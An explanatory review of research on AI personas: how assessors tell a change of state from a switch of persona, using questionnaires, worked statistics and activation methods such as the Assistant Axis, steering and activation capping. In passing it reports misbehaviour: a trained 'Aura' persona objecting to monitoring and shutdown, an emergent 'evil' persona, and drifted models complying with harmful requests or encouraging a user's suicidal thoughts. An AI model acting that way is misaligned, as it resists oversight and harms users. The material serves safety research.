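A prompt that names a trait can produce a much narrower change. Serapio-García and colleagues used adjectives such as "talkative" and "irresponsible" to set one trait at a time to one of nine levels. In one version of Flan-PaLM 62B, median openness stayed near 3 whichever other trait they changed. Extraversion and agreeableness were similarly stable. Conscientiousness and neuroticism moved more, but less than when the prompts targeted them. Yet across the same model's original 1,250 profiles, the average absolute correlation between different traits was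 about 0.39. The prompts described the desired trait so directly that they gave the model little basis for inferring the others.

An assessor can test the inference before relying on it. In the invented example, a persona that is one point more agreeable than another is about 0.76 points more conscientious on average. The sabotage training lowered agreeableness by 0.38, so the between-persona slope predicts that conscientiousness would fall by 0.29, which it did. The within-persona slope is −0.84, which predicts that conscientiousness would rise by 0.28 after the deadline, close to the actual 0.30. With a real model, the assessor would estimate both slopes from one set of personas and situations, write down the predictions, and check them against new contexts or a newly trained version.

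The outcome should include behaviour as well as questionnaire scores, since the scores may only show that a model describes itself consistently. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) changed models' Big Five traits and measured performance on capability and safety benchmarks. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) contrasted answers that were high and low in a trait within the same situation, so that differences between situations couldn't be mistaken for the trait. It then tested whether changing the trait affected how models handled broader social tasks.

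### Treating a model as a population of personas

There are several reasons to treat a model as a population of personas. It learned from text by countless people and can imitate many of them, so a single average describes it poorly. Treating it as a population also makes it possible to validate questionnaires, which, as Peereboom and colleagues point out, cannot be done on one individual. If training changes which persona is most probable, differences between personas also help predict the effects of training. Beckmann and Butlin note that the malicious persona from the insecure-code experiments recurs without a prompt that asks for it, which supports this view.

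An assessor creates a population of personas by choosing prompts, whereas a population of people exists before a psychologist samples it. Fifty biographies about gardening and pizza can produce different trait correlations from fifty about honesty and crime. Even if every persona were equally easy to elicit, it would be unclear how much weight to give each. A survey of customers' experiences should weight personas by how often customers meet them, but predicting the effect of training requires their probabilities in the model being trained, which nobody can observe directly.

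Personas may not be separate individuals. Beckmann and Butlin hypothesise a "persona space" in which each persona is a combination of positions along several dimensions inside the model, and only some regions are stable. Two prompts could then produce neighbouring points in one region instead of two members of a population. Personas from one model would also share its weights and response biases, so a correlation across a thousand prompts may mostly reflect how that model answers questionnaires.

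The analogy is therefore useful when the assessor has deliberately varied the personas and says how they were chosen. It is much weaker for repeated answers from the default assistant, which may all come from one persona. Even a well-chosen population of personas can't show how a quarrel or a deadline will affect the assistant's traits. To learn that, an assessor has to test the assistant in many quarrels and under many deadlines.

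## Telling a change of state from a switch of persona

When the default assistant's agreeableness falls after a quarrel, its state may have changed or a hostile persona may have replaced it. The selection formula fits any scores under either explanation, so every test to tell them apart has to assume that some things stay constant when only the state changes. Reasonable candidates are most of the assistant's trait profile, how it reacts to events, and what it says about itself.

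| Test | Expected after a state change | Expected after a persona switch |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores over many conversations | One cluster, which moves | Two clusters, whose sizes change |
| Correlation between answers in one conversation | High if the state lasts | High if the persona lasts |
| Full trait profile | A few related traits move | The whole profile moves to that of another persona |
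| Strengthening the cue in steps | Every conversation shifts a little further | More conversations shift, each by the full amount |
| Ending the cue | Gradual return | No return, or a sudden one |
| Self-description and commitments | Mostly unchanged | Different |

### One cluster or two

Suppose a model has two personas. Persona A appears with probability 0.75, and its answers to agreeableness items average 4.4. Persona B appears with probability 0.25, and its answers average 1.6. Within each persona, answers to individual items vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.8. The overall average is 0.75 × 4.4 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 3.7.

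The gap between the personas adds 0.75 × 0.25 × 2.8² = 1.47 to the variance of a single answer, and the noise adds 0.8² = 0.64, for a total of 2.11.

If the model draws a persona once per conversation, all the answers in that conversation come from the same persona, so any two of them correlate at 1.47/2.11 = 0.70. An average over ten items has a variance of 1.47 + 0.64/10 = 1.53 and a standard deviation of 1.24.

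If the model draws a new persona for every answer, the answers are independent, so their correlation is 0 and the ten-item average has a variance of 2.11/10 = 0.21, or a standard deviation of 0.46. But single answers have the same distribution as they would if the persona lasted, so an assessor who asks only one question per conversation can't tell the two cases apart.

Now suppose there is only one persona, whose mood varies smoothly from one conversation to the next and lasts until the conversation ends. If these moods follow a normal distribution with mean 3.7 and variance 1.47, the correlation and standard deviation are again 0.70 and 1.24.

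| | Correlation between two answers | Standard deviation of ten-item averages | Share of averages between 2.5 and 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona drawn once per conversation | 0.70 | 1.24 | Almost none |
| Persona redrawn for each answer | 0 | 0.46 | 32% |
| One persona with a lasting mood | 0.70 | 1.24 | 27% |

On this one trait, only the shape of the distribution distinguishes two lasting personas from one persona with a lasting mood. With two personas, the ten-item averages cluster around 4.4 and 1.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. With a graded mood, about a quarter of the averages fall in the gap between those clusters, and there is only a 4% chance that none of ten conversations would have an average there.

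The test is much weaker when the personas are more alike. Two equally common, bell-shaped clusters merge into a single hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. If the personas differ by 0.5 points, ten items per conversation are slightly too few to show two humps, while with forty items the centres are about four standard deviations apart. Running more conversations estimates the distribution more precisely but doesn't increase the distance between the clusters.

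The ends of the scale can also create a false cluster. The calculation above ignores them, and about 15% of its averages for the graded case are above 5. On a real scale from 1 to 5, those answers would pile up at the maximum and might look like a second persona. Using items that the default assistant answers near the middle of the scale reduces this problem. Every conversation should also use the same questionnaire wording, since two versions can produce two clusters even when the persona is the same.

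### What the correlation between answers shows

A correlation of 0.70 shows that something lasts through the conversation, but not whether it is a persona or a mood. Its decline over time doesn't distinguish the two either. If the model redraws its persona with a probability of 5% after each answer, neighbouring answers correlate at 0.66, answers ten places apart at 0.42, and answers twenty places apart at 0.25. A mood that slowly fades can produce the same decline.

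Models tend to imitate their earlier answers, so the correlation may also have nothing to do with a persona or a mood. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measures this carryover by treating a conversation as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each behaviour depends on the one before. Carryover was strongest for refusals and weakest for hallucinations, and it disappeared when the conversation was incoherent. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed largely the same patterns as open models. A high correlation on one kind of question may therefore depend more on how strongly that behaviour carries over than on the persona.

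Separate copies of the conversation avoid this imitation, but then it matters whether the model had settled on a persona before the assessor made the copies.

### When a persona becomes fixed

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions as an analogy. A model playing the game can name a different object when the user regenerates its final reply, which suggests that a model need not have settled on a persona either. On this view, a persona lasts because it fits the text so far. They mention an exception, that a model could record its object in a hidden monologue or in coded form in its visible replies.

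Several later studies have tested whether models hold on to a hidden choice. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then asked whether it was a particular number. They asked about each of the ten numbers in 200 separate trials. If a model has chosen a number and answers honestly, its probabilities of saying "yes" to the ten numbers must add up to 1. For 11 of the models the sum was below 0.05, because they said "no" to almost every number.

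One version of GPT-4o came close, with a sum of 1.09 for ten numbers. But its sum was 2.18 for the numbers 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20, so the first result was probably a coincidence.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran a similar test on two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models were prompted to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then contained the same text, so no run could contain a choice the others lacked. When asked later, the models gave answers spread over all ten options. When the prompt included the secret choice, they assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

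In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had models choose a secret word and respond to guessed letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation, asked for the word in one copy, and asked in the others whether it was each of five words that fitted the clues. The models confirmed the word they had revealed, and no other, in 2 to 12% of games. This rose to between 82 and 98% when the prompt included the models' earlier reasoning, which standard chat interfaces discard between turns.

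Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model without private memory can't do better. If the visible conversation fits two possible secret words, there is some guess for which the correct reply depends on which word is the secret. But the model's reply depends only on the visible conversation, so it can't be right for both words. The proof tacitly assumes that the secret could have been either word, so it doesn't apply to a model that chose "jazz" in every game, which would be perfectly consistent.

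The same exception applies to personas. A model can enact the default assistant every time without writing anything down. But if two runs contain identical text and no hidden reasoning, the model can't be set to continue as persona A in one and persona B in the other. In the two-persona example, the model can therefore draw a persona "once per conversation" only if its first replies reveal which one.

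This affects at what point an assessor should copy the conversation. If each item goes into a separate copy before the model has replied, every copy draws its own persona. The answers will then be uncorrelated, even if each persona would have lasted through a real conversation.

A better design copies the conversation after the model has written an opening reply, such as an account of its morning. The assessor checks whether answers are more alike among copies with the same opening than among copies with different openings. Copying at successively later points shows when the persona becomes fixed. About 75% of copies made at the start should answer as A and 25% as B, but once the text has revealed the persona, nearly all copies of one conversation should agree. A graded mood can become fixed in the same way, so this design shows when a difference arises but not what kind of difference it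 is.

### Whether the whole profile moves

If a hostile persona has replaced the assistant, all the traits should take on the hostile persona's values. Testing this requires a reference profile of each persona. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) measures this profile after a model receives its persona prompt but before it interacts with other models. The profile covers 12 traits, each with its own yes-or-no questions, and a trait's score is the share of answers that match the trait. Traits that score above 0.85 count as core traits.

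In this invented example, the assessor has reference profiles for two personas and tests the model after two quarrels.

| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Hostile persona | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| After quarrel 1 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| After quarrel 2 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

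Agreeableness is the same after both quarrels. The other traits also match the hostile persona's after quarrel 1, but they stay close to the assistant's after quarrel 2, which suggests that quarrel 2 caused a change of state rather than a switch of persona.

Choosing the nearest reference profile would give the wrong answer for quarrel 2. Its Euclidean distance across the five traits is 1.95 points from the assistant and 1.79 from the hostile persona, because the large drop in agreeableness outweighs the four traits that hardly moved. A profile should therefore count as a match only if it is close to a known persona on nearly every trait.

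It is hard to say how closely a profile must match the reference profile, because a new persona may be weaker when it appears in the middle of a conversation. *Modeling Complex Behaviors* (2026) instructed models that process both images and text to change their personality partway through a conversation. The models did change, scoring 4.4 on neuroticism after an instruction to be neurotic and 1.0 after the opposite instruction. But the new personality was generally less extreme than when the model received only that instruction. For example, an instruction to have low openness brought the score down to 2.3 after a switch and to 1.0 on its own. An assessor can allow for this by measuring the reference profile both after a deliberate switch and in a fresh conversation.

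Comparing many personas can also show whether switches are common. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) measured 100 personas before and after life events. Their initial scores on a trait had a standard deviation of about 0.7, but the standard deviation of the changes caused by an event was typically only 0.19. If the events had replaced each persona with another one at random, the changes would have had a standard deviation of about 1.0 (0.7 × √2). If the events had turned every persona into the default assistant, the figure would have been about 0.7. Neither happened on a large scale, since the personas kept most of their differences. The paper considers such uniform changes unrealistic, because people's changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.8.

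A profile can include more than questionnaire scores. *ContextEcho* (2026), which studies persona drift during long coding sessions, combines a judge model's ratings with simple features such as hedging, response length and the number of dashes. The two measures agreed, so the drift wasn't just a quirk of the judge. However, a long coding session may make a model's style terser without changing its persona. Reactions are more informative than style, so the reference could also include how each persona characteristically responds to a quarrel or good news (its persona-by-situation interaction).

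The profile test has two other weaknesses. A state can affect several traits at once, as the deadline did when it made every persona less agreeable and more conscientious. And a persona the assessor has never measured has no reference profile, so a switch to it may look like an unusual state of the assistant.

### Strengthening the cue

The assessor can also vary the strength of the cue, for instance by having the user send zero, two, four or more hostile messages before the test. Suppose average agreeableness after four messages is 3.0, halfway between 4.4 and 1.6. If the persona's state is changing, most conversations should score near 3.0. If the model is switching personas, half should score near 4.4 and half near 1.6.

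A sudden drop in the average is not, by itself, reliable evidence of a switch of persona. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) show why in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters up to 128 questions already answered in the manner of a target persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Then they asked whether a new statement was something the model would say, and recorded the probability of the answer that fitted the persona. As the number of examples grew, this probability rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off.

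Bigelow and colleagues explain the curve as the result of steadily accumulating evidence. In their account, the model weighs the target persona against everything else, and each example adds a little less evidence than the one before:

log odds = *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

*N* is the number of examples, *b* is the log odds of the target persona without any examples, and *γ* and *α* are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. The probability of the persona is 1/(1 + exp(−log odds)). With the invented values *b* = −8, *γ* = 2 and *α* = 0.5, it rises as follows:

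| Examples | 0 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | −8 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability of the persona | 0.03% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The persona becomes more likely than the alternative after (−*b*/*γ*)^(1/(1−*α*)) examples, which is 16 here. The first four examples raise its probability by less than 2 percentage points, while going from 9 to 25 examples raises it by 76 points.

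 Bigelow and colleagues' model predicted the probabilities in data it had not been fitted to very well, with an average correlation of 0.98, and it predicted the crossover points almost as accurately. (Some of these tests also altered the models' activations.)

Gradual evidence can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. But the curve doesn't show that one persona replaced another, because a single persona with a gradually rising trait can produce the same curve. Psychologists often use this S-shaped curve to describe how the probability of a "yes" depends on a person's trait level. The formula stays the same if we read the log odds as the persona's level of narcissism minus the level needed to agree with the statement. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages and considered only two alternatives at a time, so their data don't distinguish between these explanations.

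Comparing a mild statement, such as "I enjoy winning arguments", with a severe one, such as "I would ruin a friend to get ahead", could separate a change of state from a switch of persona. If a trait is rising gradually, the model should start to agree with the mild statement after fewer examples than it needs for the severe one. If a ruthless persona is replacing the assistant, both answers should be halfway to their new values after the same number of examples. The test fails if the model passes through a moderately ruthless persona on the way, since its answer to the mild statement would then also change first.

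### Ending the cue

An assessor can end a quarrel by deleting it from the conversation or by changing the subject. Deleting it can't show whether the quarrel caused a change of state or a switch of persona. In either case, the model receives the original text again, so its scores must return to their starting point, apart from sampling noise.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) shows how much the two methods differ, though it uses factual questions instead of trait items. A simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer and then withdrew the claim. Shnaidman measured the "hysteresis gap", the probability of the wrong answer after the withdrawal minus its probability in a conversation without pressure. The study tested seven open models on two sets of questions, making 14 model-and-question-set pairs.

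| What happened after the pressure | Pairs that returned to the baseline |
|---|---|
| The text stayed, and the user retracted the claim, a system instruction warned about it or the model checked itself | 2 to 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaced the text | 11 of 14 |
| The text was gone | 14 of 14 |

On one set of questions, Mistral-7B still assigned 66 percentage points more probability to the wrong answer than at the start, even after the user had asked it to ignore the earlier messages. The study used small, older models, and a trait may recover more easily than a fact, but the results show that an apology from the user doesn't restore the original conditions.

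The informative test is therefore to keep the quarrel in the conversation and return to a neutral topic such as coding or writing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that conversations about therapy and philosophy can themselves draw models away from the default assistant, so those topics are less suitable.

*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) uses a suitable design to study personal disclosure. One conversation becomes more personal over seven turns and then returns to small talk, while a matched conversation stays with small talk throughout. The effect that remains at turn *t* is the retention ratio:

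*R*ₜ = Δₜ/Δ₇

Δₜ is the difference between the two conversations at turn *t*. If a quarrel lowers agreeableness by 0.8 points relative to the matched conversation, and the difference is still 0.4 points after five neutral turns, the retention ratio is 0.5. The assistant may have recovered halfway in every conversation, as one would expect of a fading state, or completely in half of them and not at all in the others, which suggests switching. The assessor has to look at the individual conversations to tell which happened.

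A lasting effect is weak evidence of a switch of persona, because the insults are still in the text and even an unchanged persona might remain guarded towards someone who insulted it.

Scores that take a different path on the way back are also weak evidence of a persona switch, because one continuous state can produce path dependence that might look like one. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026), agents had an explicit mood variable that changed continuously. The area between the mood's path as it fell and its path as it recovered was zero without any memory of earlier moods, 4.4 with simple persistence and 21.2 when the mood had a lot of inertia.

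### Self-description and commitments

A nurse in a bad mood should still have the same name, history and reasons for becoming a nurse. An assessor can ask about these before and after the cue. *SPASM* (2026) repeatedly asks personas about their concerns, emotions and motivation, converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and measures how far that vector is from the first answer's. Its designers expect motivation to be fairly stable over short and medium periods. A change in emotion therefore suggests a change of state, unless motivation has changed too, which suggests a switch of persona.

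The distance can also grow when a persona expresses the same motive in different words. Asking the question several times in copies of the original conversation shows how much of the distance comes from rephrasing.

A persona can be inconsistent only about details that have already been established. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, point out that a few traits fit many people. If a prompt describes a 34-year-old nurse, she may have two children in one conversation and none in another. This isn't a switch of persona, because the prompt didn't specify whether she had children. Kang and colleagues recommend adding such details to the context once they appear, so that later answers can stay consistent with them.

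The same mistake can happen within a conversation. When Shkolnikov repeatedly asked models about a secret choice they had never made, their answers changed from one question to the next, which looked like drift. The drift almost disappeared once the choice was in the text. The assessor should therefore have the persona state its commitments before the quarrel, for example by promising to give honest but gentle feedback on an essay.

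Even a clear contradiction may be an ordinary error. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. It got through only 13.5% of the games without contradicting itself, and only 21% when they told it the object at every step. So most of the contradictions don't require the model to have changed its object. Newer models may contradict themselves less. An assessor can estimate the error rate by asking the same questions in conversations without a quarrel.

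Continuity is also weak evidence that the persona is the same, because a new persona can read everything its predecessor wrote, give the same name and repeat the same promise. Whether it keeps the promise is a better test. After the quarrel, the assessor could hand over the essay and see whether the feedback is still gentle, although the original persona might also break its promise if it were angry.

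Asking the model whether it is still the same persona doesn't help much. Shkolnikov found that explanations of a choice matched whatever choice was already in the text, even one drawn at random. A model's account of its earlier persona may likewise be a plausible reading of the transcript.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Many similar personas can look like one persona with a graded state. Suppose a model has ten personas whose average agreeableness scores are 0.3 points apart. With ten items per conversation, the clusters overlap to form one smooth distribution. More items would separate them, but one could then posit a hundred personas 0.03 points apart. The continuous persona variable that Zhang and colleagues use is the limit of these ever-finer divisions, and their formula contains no boundary between a small change of state and a move to a neighbouring persona.

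Conversely, one persona can have two modes. A teacher may be stern in the classroom and playful in the staffroom, with little in between. If we call A and B in the worked example "modes" instead of "personas", every probability stays the same, so we cannot tell which name is right from any number of conversations. The full profile helps only if we have already decided how much it can vary within one persona.

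That decision may be partly a matter of convention. Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single correct way to count the individuals associated with a language model, and cite a proposal to count them differently in different contexts. An assessor should therefore define what counts as a switch before collecting the data. For example, a study might require that at least four of five traits come within 0.4 points of another known persona's profile and stay there for ten neutral turns. A developer worried about harmful behaviour might choose a stricter or looser rule than a researcher simulating survey respondents.

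The assessor can still test which description predicts better, for example by fitting a two-cluster model and a graded model to half of the conversations and comparing their predictions for the other half. In the worked example, if there really are two clusters, each new conversation multiplies the odds of the two-cluster model over a normal distribution by about 2.8 on average, and five conversations multiply them by about 170. If the lower cluster also matches a known hostile profile, and mild and severe items change together, treating the change as a switch will help predict what the model does next, even if the boundary between personas is a matter of convention.

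## Using the model's internal activations as evidence of a switch

Behavioural tests infer the active persona from the text a model writes. If the model's weights are public, an assessor can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while writing. This doesn't require a questionnaire, which could itself change the scores.

### Activations and directions

A model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, the list has 5,120 numbers. A direction is another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products gives the projection, which measures how far the activations point in that direction.

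Suppose a model has only three numbers per token and the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). A token with activations (2, 1, 3) has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, while one with activations (1, 4, 1) has a projection of 1.4. If the direction represents similarity to the default assistant, the first token is more assistant-like. The middle number doesn't affect the result, so it could represent something else, such as the topic.

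### Building the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues looked for such a direction in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They compiled 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and five prompts for each.
2. Under each prompt, the model answered 240 questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" This gave 1,200 answers per role.
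3. A judge model sorted the answers into those that fully enacted the role, those that partly enacted it and those that didn't. The researchers discarded the last group.
4. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a role vector. Full and partial enactments had separate vectors, and each needed at least ten answers.
5. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the role vectors differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on.
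6. They averaged the default assistant's activations on the same questions and subtracted the average of the fully enacted roles. The result is the Assistant Axis.

The third step guards against persona prompts that don't work. But one sign that an answer fully enacted the persona was that it didn't mention being an AI, so the axis may partly measure whether the speaker presents itself as an AI.

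Four components explained 70% of the variance among the role vectors in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Personas therefore differ along far fewer dimensions than the activations have. However, each role vector is an average over many answers, so the 70% doesn't include how much one persona's activations vary from answer to answer.

Activations in ordinary conversations vary for many reasons besides persona. In 18,777 replies to messages from a public chat dataset, the components explained only 19.4 to 33.6% of the variance in activations. Personas may account for even less, since the same directions could also carry information about topic or style.

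The first component was very similar in all three models, with fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default assistant was close to the evaluator end of this component but nearer the middle on the others. The Assistant Axis pointed in a similar direction to the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer (1 means the same direction and 0 unrelated).

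### Which conversations cause persona drift

Lu and colleagues call a model's movement away from its usual persona "persona drift". They measured it by having three other models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end of the scale when discussing coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI.

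Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the models describe their experience and requests for a particular literary voice moved them away from it.

Coding may not be safe from drift over longer periods. *ContextEcho* tested 23 models from 10 organisations and found that some drifted substantially during long sessions as coding agents. Compacting the conversation history didn't reliably reverse the drift. The benchmark measured behaviour rather than activations, so its findings don't directly contradict the activation-based result.

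The content of a user's message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the model's position in its next reply, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the previous position. This would suggest that the model's position reflects a state that follows the situation rather than a persona that persists.

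The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because successive messages tend to resemble each other. If a user sends ten sad messages in a row, the model may stay far from the assistant end because each message moves it there, or because the first one did and the effect lasted. A better test would be to send the same message after a coding conversation and after a therapy conversation, then compare the model's positions.

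### Predicting harmful replies

The researchers tested whether drift predicts harm by giving Qwen a role and an unrelated question, recording its position in the reply, and then making a harmful request. They used 275 roles, ten first questions and 440 harmful requests. The position in the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful replies in the second turn at 0.39 to 0.52, so it explained about 15 to 27% of the variation.

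Replies close to the assistant end of the axis were very rarely followed by harmful ones, but distance from that end did not reliably indicate which persona was active. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, and only the demons were especially likely to comply. An assessor can therefore use the axis as a warning of a switch, but needs other evidence to identify the new persona.

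### What steering shows about cause

A correlation doesn't show that the position influences behaviour. To test whether it does, Lu and colleagues added a multiple of the axis to the activations while the model was writing, a method called steering. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the assistant end of the axis, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than ten years of experience.

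With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, theatrical style, while Qwen often invented a human biography for itself. The persona at the far end of the axis therefore differs between models.

Steering towards the assistant end made models less likely to comply with prompts that asked them to play harmful characters. The researchers also tried a gentler intervention, activation capping, which changes the activations only when the projection falls below a threshold *τ*:

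*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the axis and *h*·*v* is the projection. In the invented example, a threshold of 2 leaves the projection of 3.6 unchanged and raises the projection of 1.4 to 2. Capping activations at several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability benchmarks. The researchers chose the best settings using these same measures, so the result may somewhat overstate the benefit.

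They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong, applying capping to the model while keeping the user messages the same. Llama had originally encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, but with capping it identified them as signs of serious distress. This suggests that movement along the axis contributed to the original behaviour.

Steering a model strongly in any direction might disturb it, so steering experiments need a control. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared directions for traits such as sycophancy with random directions and with directions calculated from shuffled labels, all applied at the same strength. The trait directions had effects 3 to 10 times as large as the controls, so disturbance alone couldn't explain the results.

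But even a well-controlled steering experiment doesn't distinguish a state change from a persona switch. The next reply could be more agreeable either because the intervention calmed an angry assistant or because it replaced a hostile persona with the assistant.

### Distance without a boundary

The axis measures how far a model is from its default, but not where one persona ends and another begins. Suppose the assistant's usual projection is 3.6, a hostile persona's is 0.4, and a reply after a quarrel averages 2.0 over its tokens. The assistant may be in an unusual state, or a third persona may be active. The reply may also have started at 3.6 and ended at 0.4.

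The assessor would detect the last case by looking at individual tokens. To separate the other two, the assessor can compare the complete activations with reference vectors for several personas, just as the behavioural test compares complete trait profiles. The same comparison could show whether Kovač and colleagues' Tolkien characters faded gradually in long conversations or were replaced by the default assistant.

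The researchers set the threshold for capping at the 25th percentile of the projections in their data because that gave the best compromise between safety and capability. They didn't base it on a gap in the projections, so it isn't a boundary between personas either.

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes something closer to a switch in Gemma 3 4B. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active in 8% of the default assistant's samples but in 91 to 100% of samples with a prompted persona. When the feature was active, its strength was similar in both.

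Suppressing this feature and a related one made the model sound like an assistant describing a character instead of speaking as the character. Strong emotions from the user could also activate the related feature without a persona prompt. It was active in up to 23% of the assistant's samples when users expressed stress, compared with 4% overall.

This still doesn't distinguish one persona from another, because the first feature was active for a janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog. The personas also kept many of the assistant's features. One that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and all four personas. The personas may therefore be roles that the assistant plays rather than replacements for it.

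Some of the abruptness may also come from the tool. This kind of autoencoder sets values below a threshold to zero, so a gradually rising signal would seem to switch on suddenly. The pattern varied between models. In conversations with emotional users, Gemma entered the immersed mode at once, while Llama 3.1 8B entered it gradually over several turns.

### Evidence for stable regions

Beckmann and Butlin hypothesise that there are stable regions that would attract a model and hold it there. These regions could supply the missing boundaries. Small movements within a region would count as state changes, and moves between regions would count as persona switches.

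Their evidence for the three candidate regions varies in strength:

- **The assistant.** Models normally start here and leave only under pressure from the conversation. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, Qwen began to play a broker of illegal financial information, but practical questions brought it back to its usual range on the axis. It then refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport.
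- **The "evil" persona.** Training on bad medical advice and training on dangerous sports advice moved models in very similar directions. Another study found it difficult to bring a model back once it had entered this region during a conversation.
- **Aura.** Training a model on 600 short exchanges in which it claims to be conscious also made it object to monitoring and shutdown, so several dispositions changed together.

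Similar directions of movement don't show that there is a gap between the start and the end. A model staying in the Aura region doesn't show a gap either if the user keeps asking about its inner experience. Practical questions may have brought the broker back because they suit the assistant, not because the model was drawn to that region.

A stronger test would move a model to several points between the assistant and Aura, then stop the pressure and send the same neutral messages from each point. If there are two stable regions, conversations on one side of a boundary should return to the assistant, and those on the other side should continue towards Aura. If there is only one, all of them should return to the assistant. Running the neutral messages alone in a fresh conversation would show where they place the model.

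Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen behaved like Aura and shifted the stored activations from its earlier replies slightly towards the assistant, leaving the text unchanged. When asked who it was, Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten before the edit and a language model every time after it. This preliminary experiment shows that earlier activations influence the current persona, which might help explain how a persona persists, although a lasting mood could work in the same way.

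In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for stable regions in what models write. They had pairs of identical models debate 20 topics for 20 turns, and converted each reply into a vector representing its meaning. They report that each model's debates ended in a region distinct from those of other models, and that a few repeated runs ended in similar places.

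One of the study's measures is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and the study treats a value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the distance includes the spread of both models' endpoints, so two models with equal spread would score 2 even if their endpoints overlapped completely. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The study also compares different models, whereas the hypothesis requires separate regions within one model. An assessor could test for these by starting one model's conversations from many personas and checking whether they end in a few regions.

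### Holding the situation fixed

A direction that separates friendly replies from hostile ones may only reflect the difference between pleasant conversations and quarrels. *From Representations to Behaviors* avoids this problem by using matched high-trait and low-trait reactions, with 500 pairs for each Big Five trait. The researchers recorded which autoencoder features were active in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, then steered the model with promising features and kept those that changed its answers in the expected way.

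To check that a feature responded to more than particular words, they paraphrased all the pairs:

| Trait | Original, high and low | Paraphrased, high and low |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 202, 45 | 224, 64 |
| Conscientiousness | 347, 31 | 349, 20 |
| Extraversion | 429, 110 | 446, 148 |
| Neuroticism | 322, 48 | 252, 101 |
| Openness | 234, 102 | 208, 113 |

The numbers show how many of the 500 reactions of each kind activated the chosen feature. The difference for agreeableness hardly changed with the new wording, but the difference for neuroticism fell from 274 to 151, so the neuroticism feature depended partly on the original wording.

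Steering with the chosen features also shifted trait-related choices in a separate set of situations. An assessor could use such features to repeat the profile test on the model's activations after a quarrel. However, a feature for a trait doesn't identify a particular persona, because both a nurse and a con artist can become less agreeable.

### Topic and style

Even in the same situation, a ghost's replies differ from a consultant's in vocabulary and rhythm as well as character. To control for this, Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had Qwen2.5-14B read the same reply twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious, so the difference in activations can't come from the words of the reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting persona directions had an overlap of 0.18 with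 style directions and 0.10 with topic directions. The persona directions were therefore mostly distinct from both, but a change in style could still look like a small change in persona.

Because the two prompts in this control contain different words and the model reads the reply instead of writing it, the difference in activations may partly reflect the description rather than an enacted persona.

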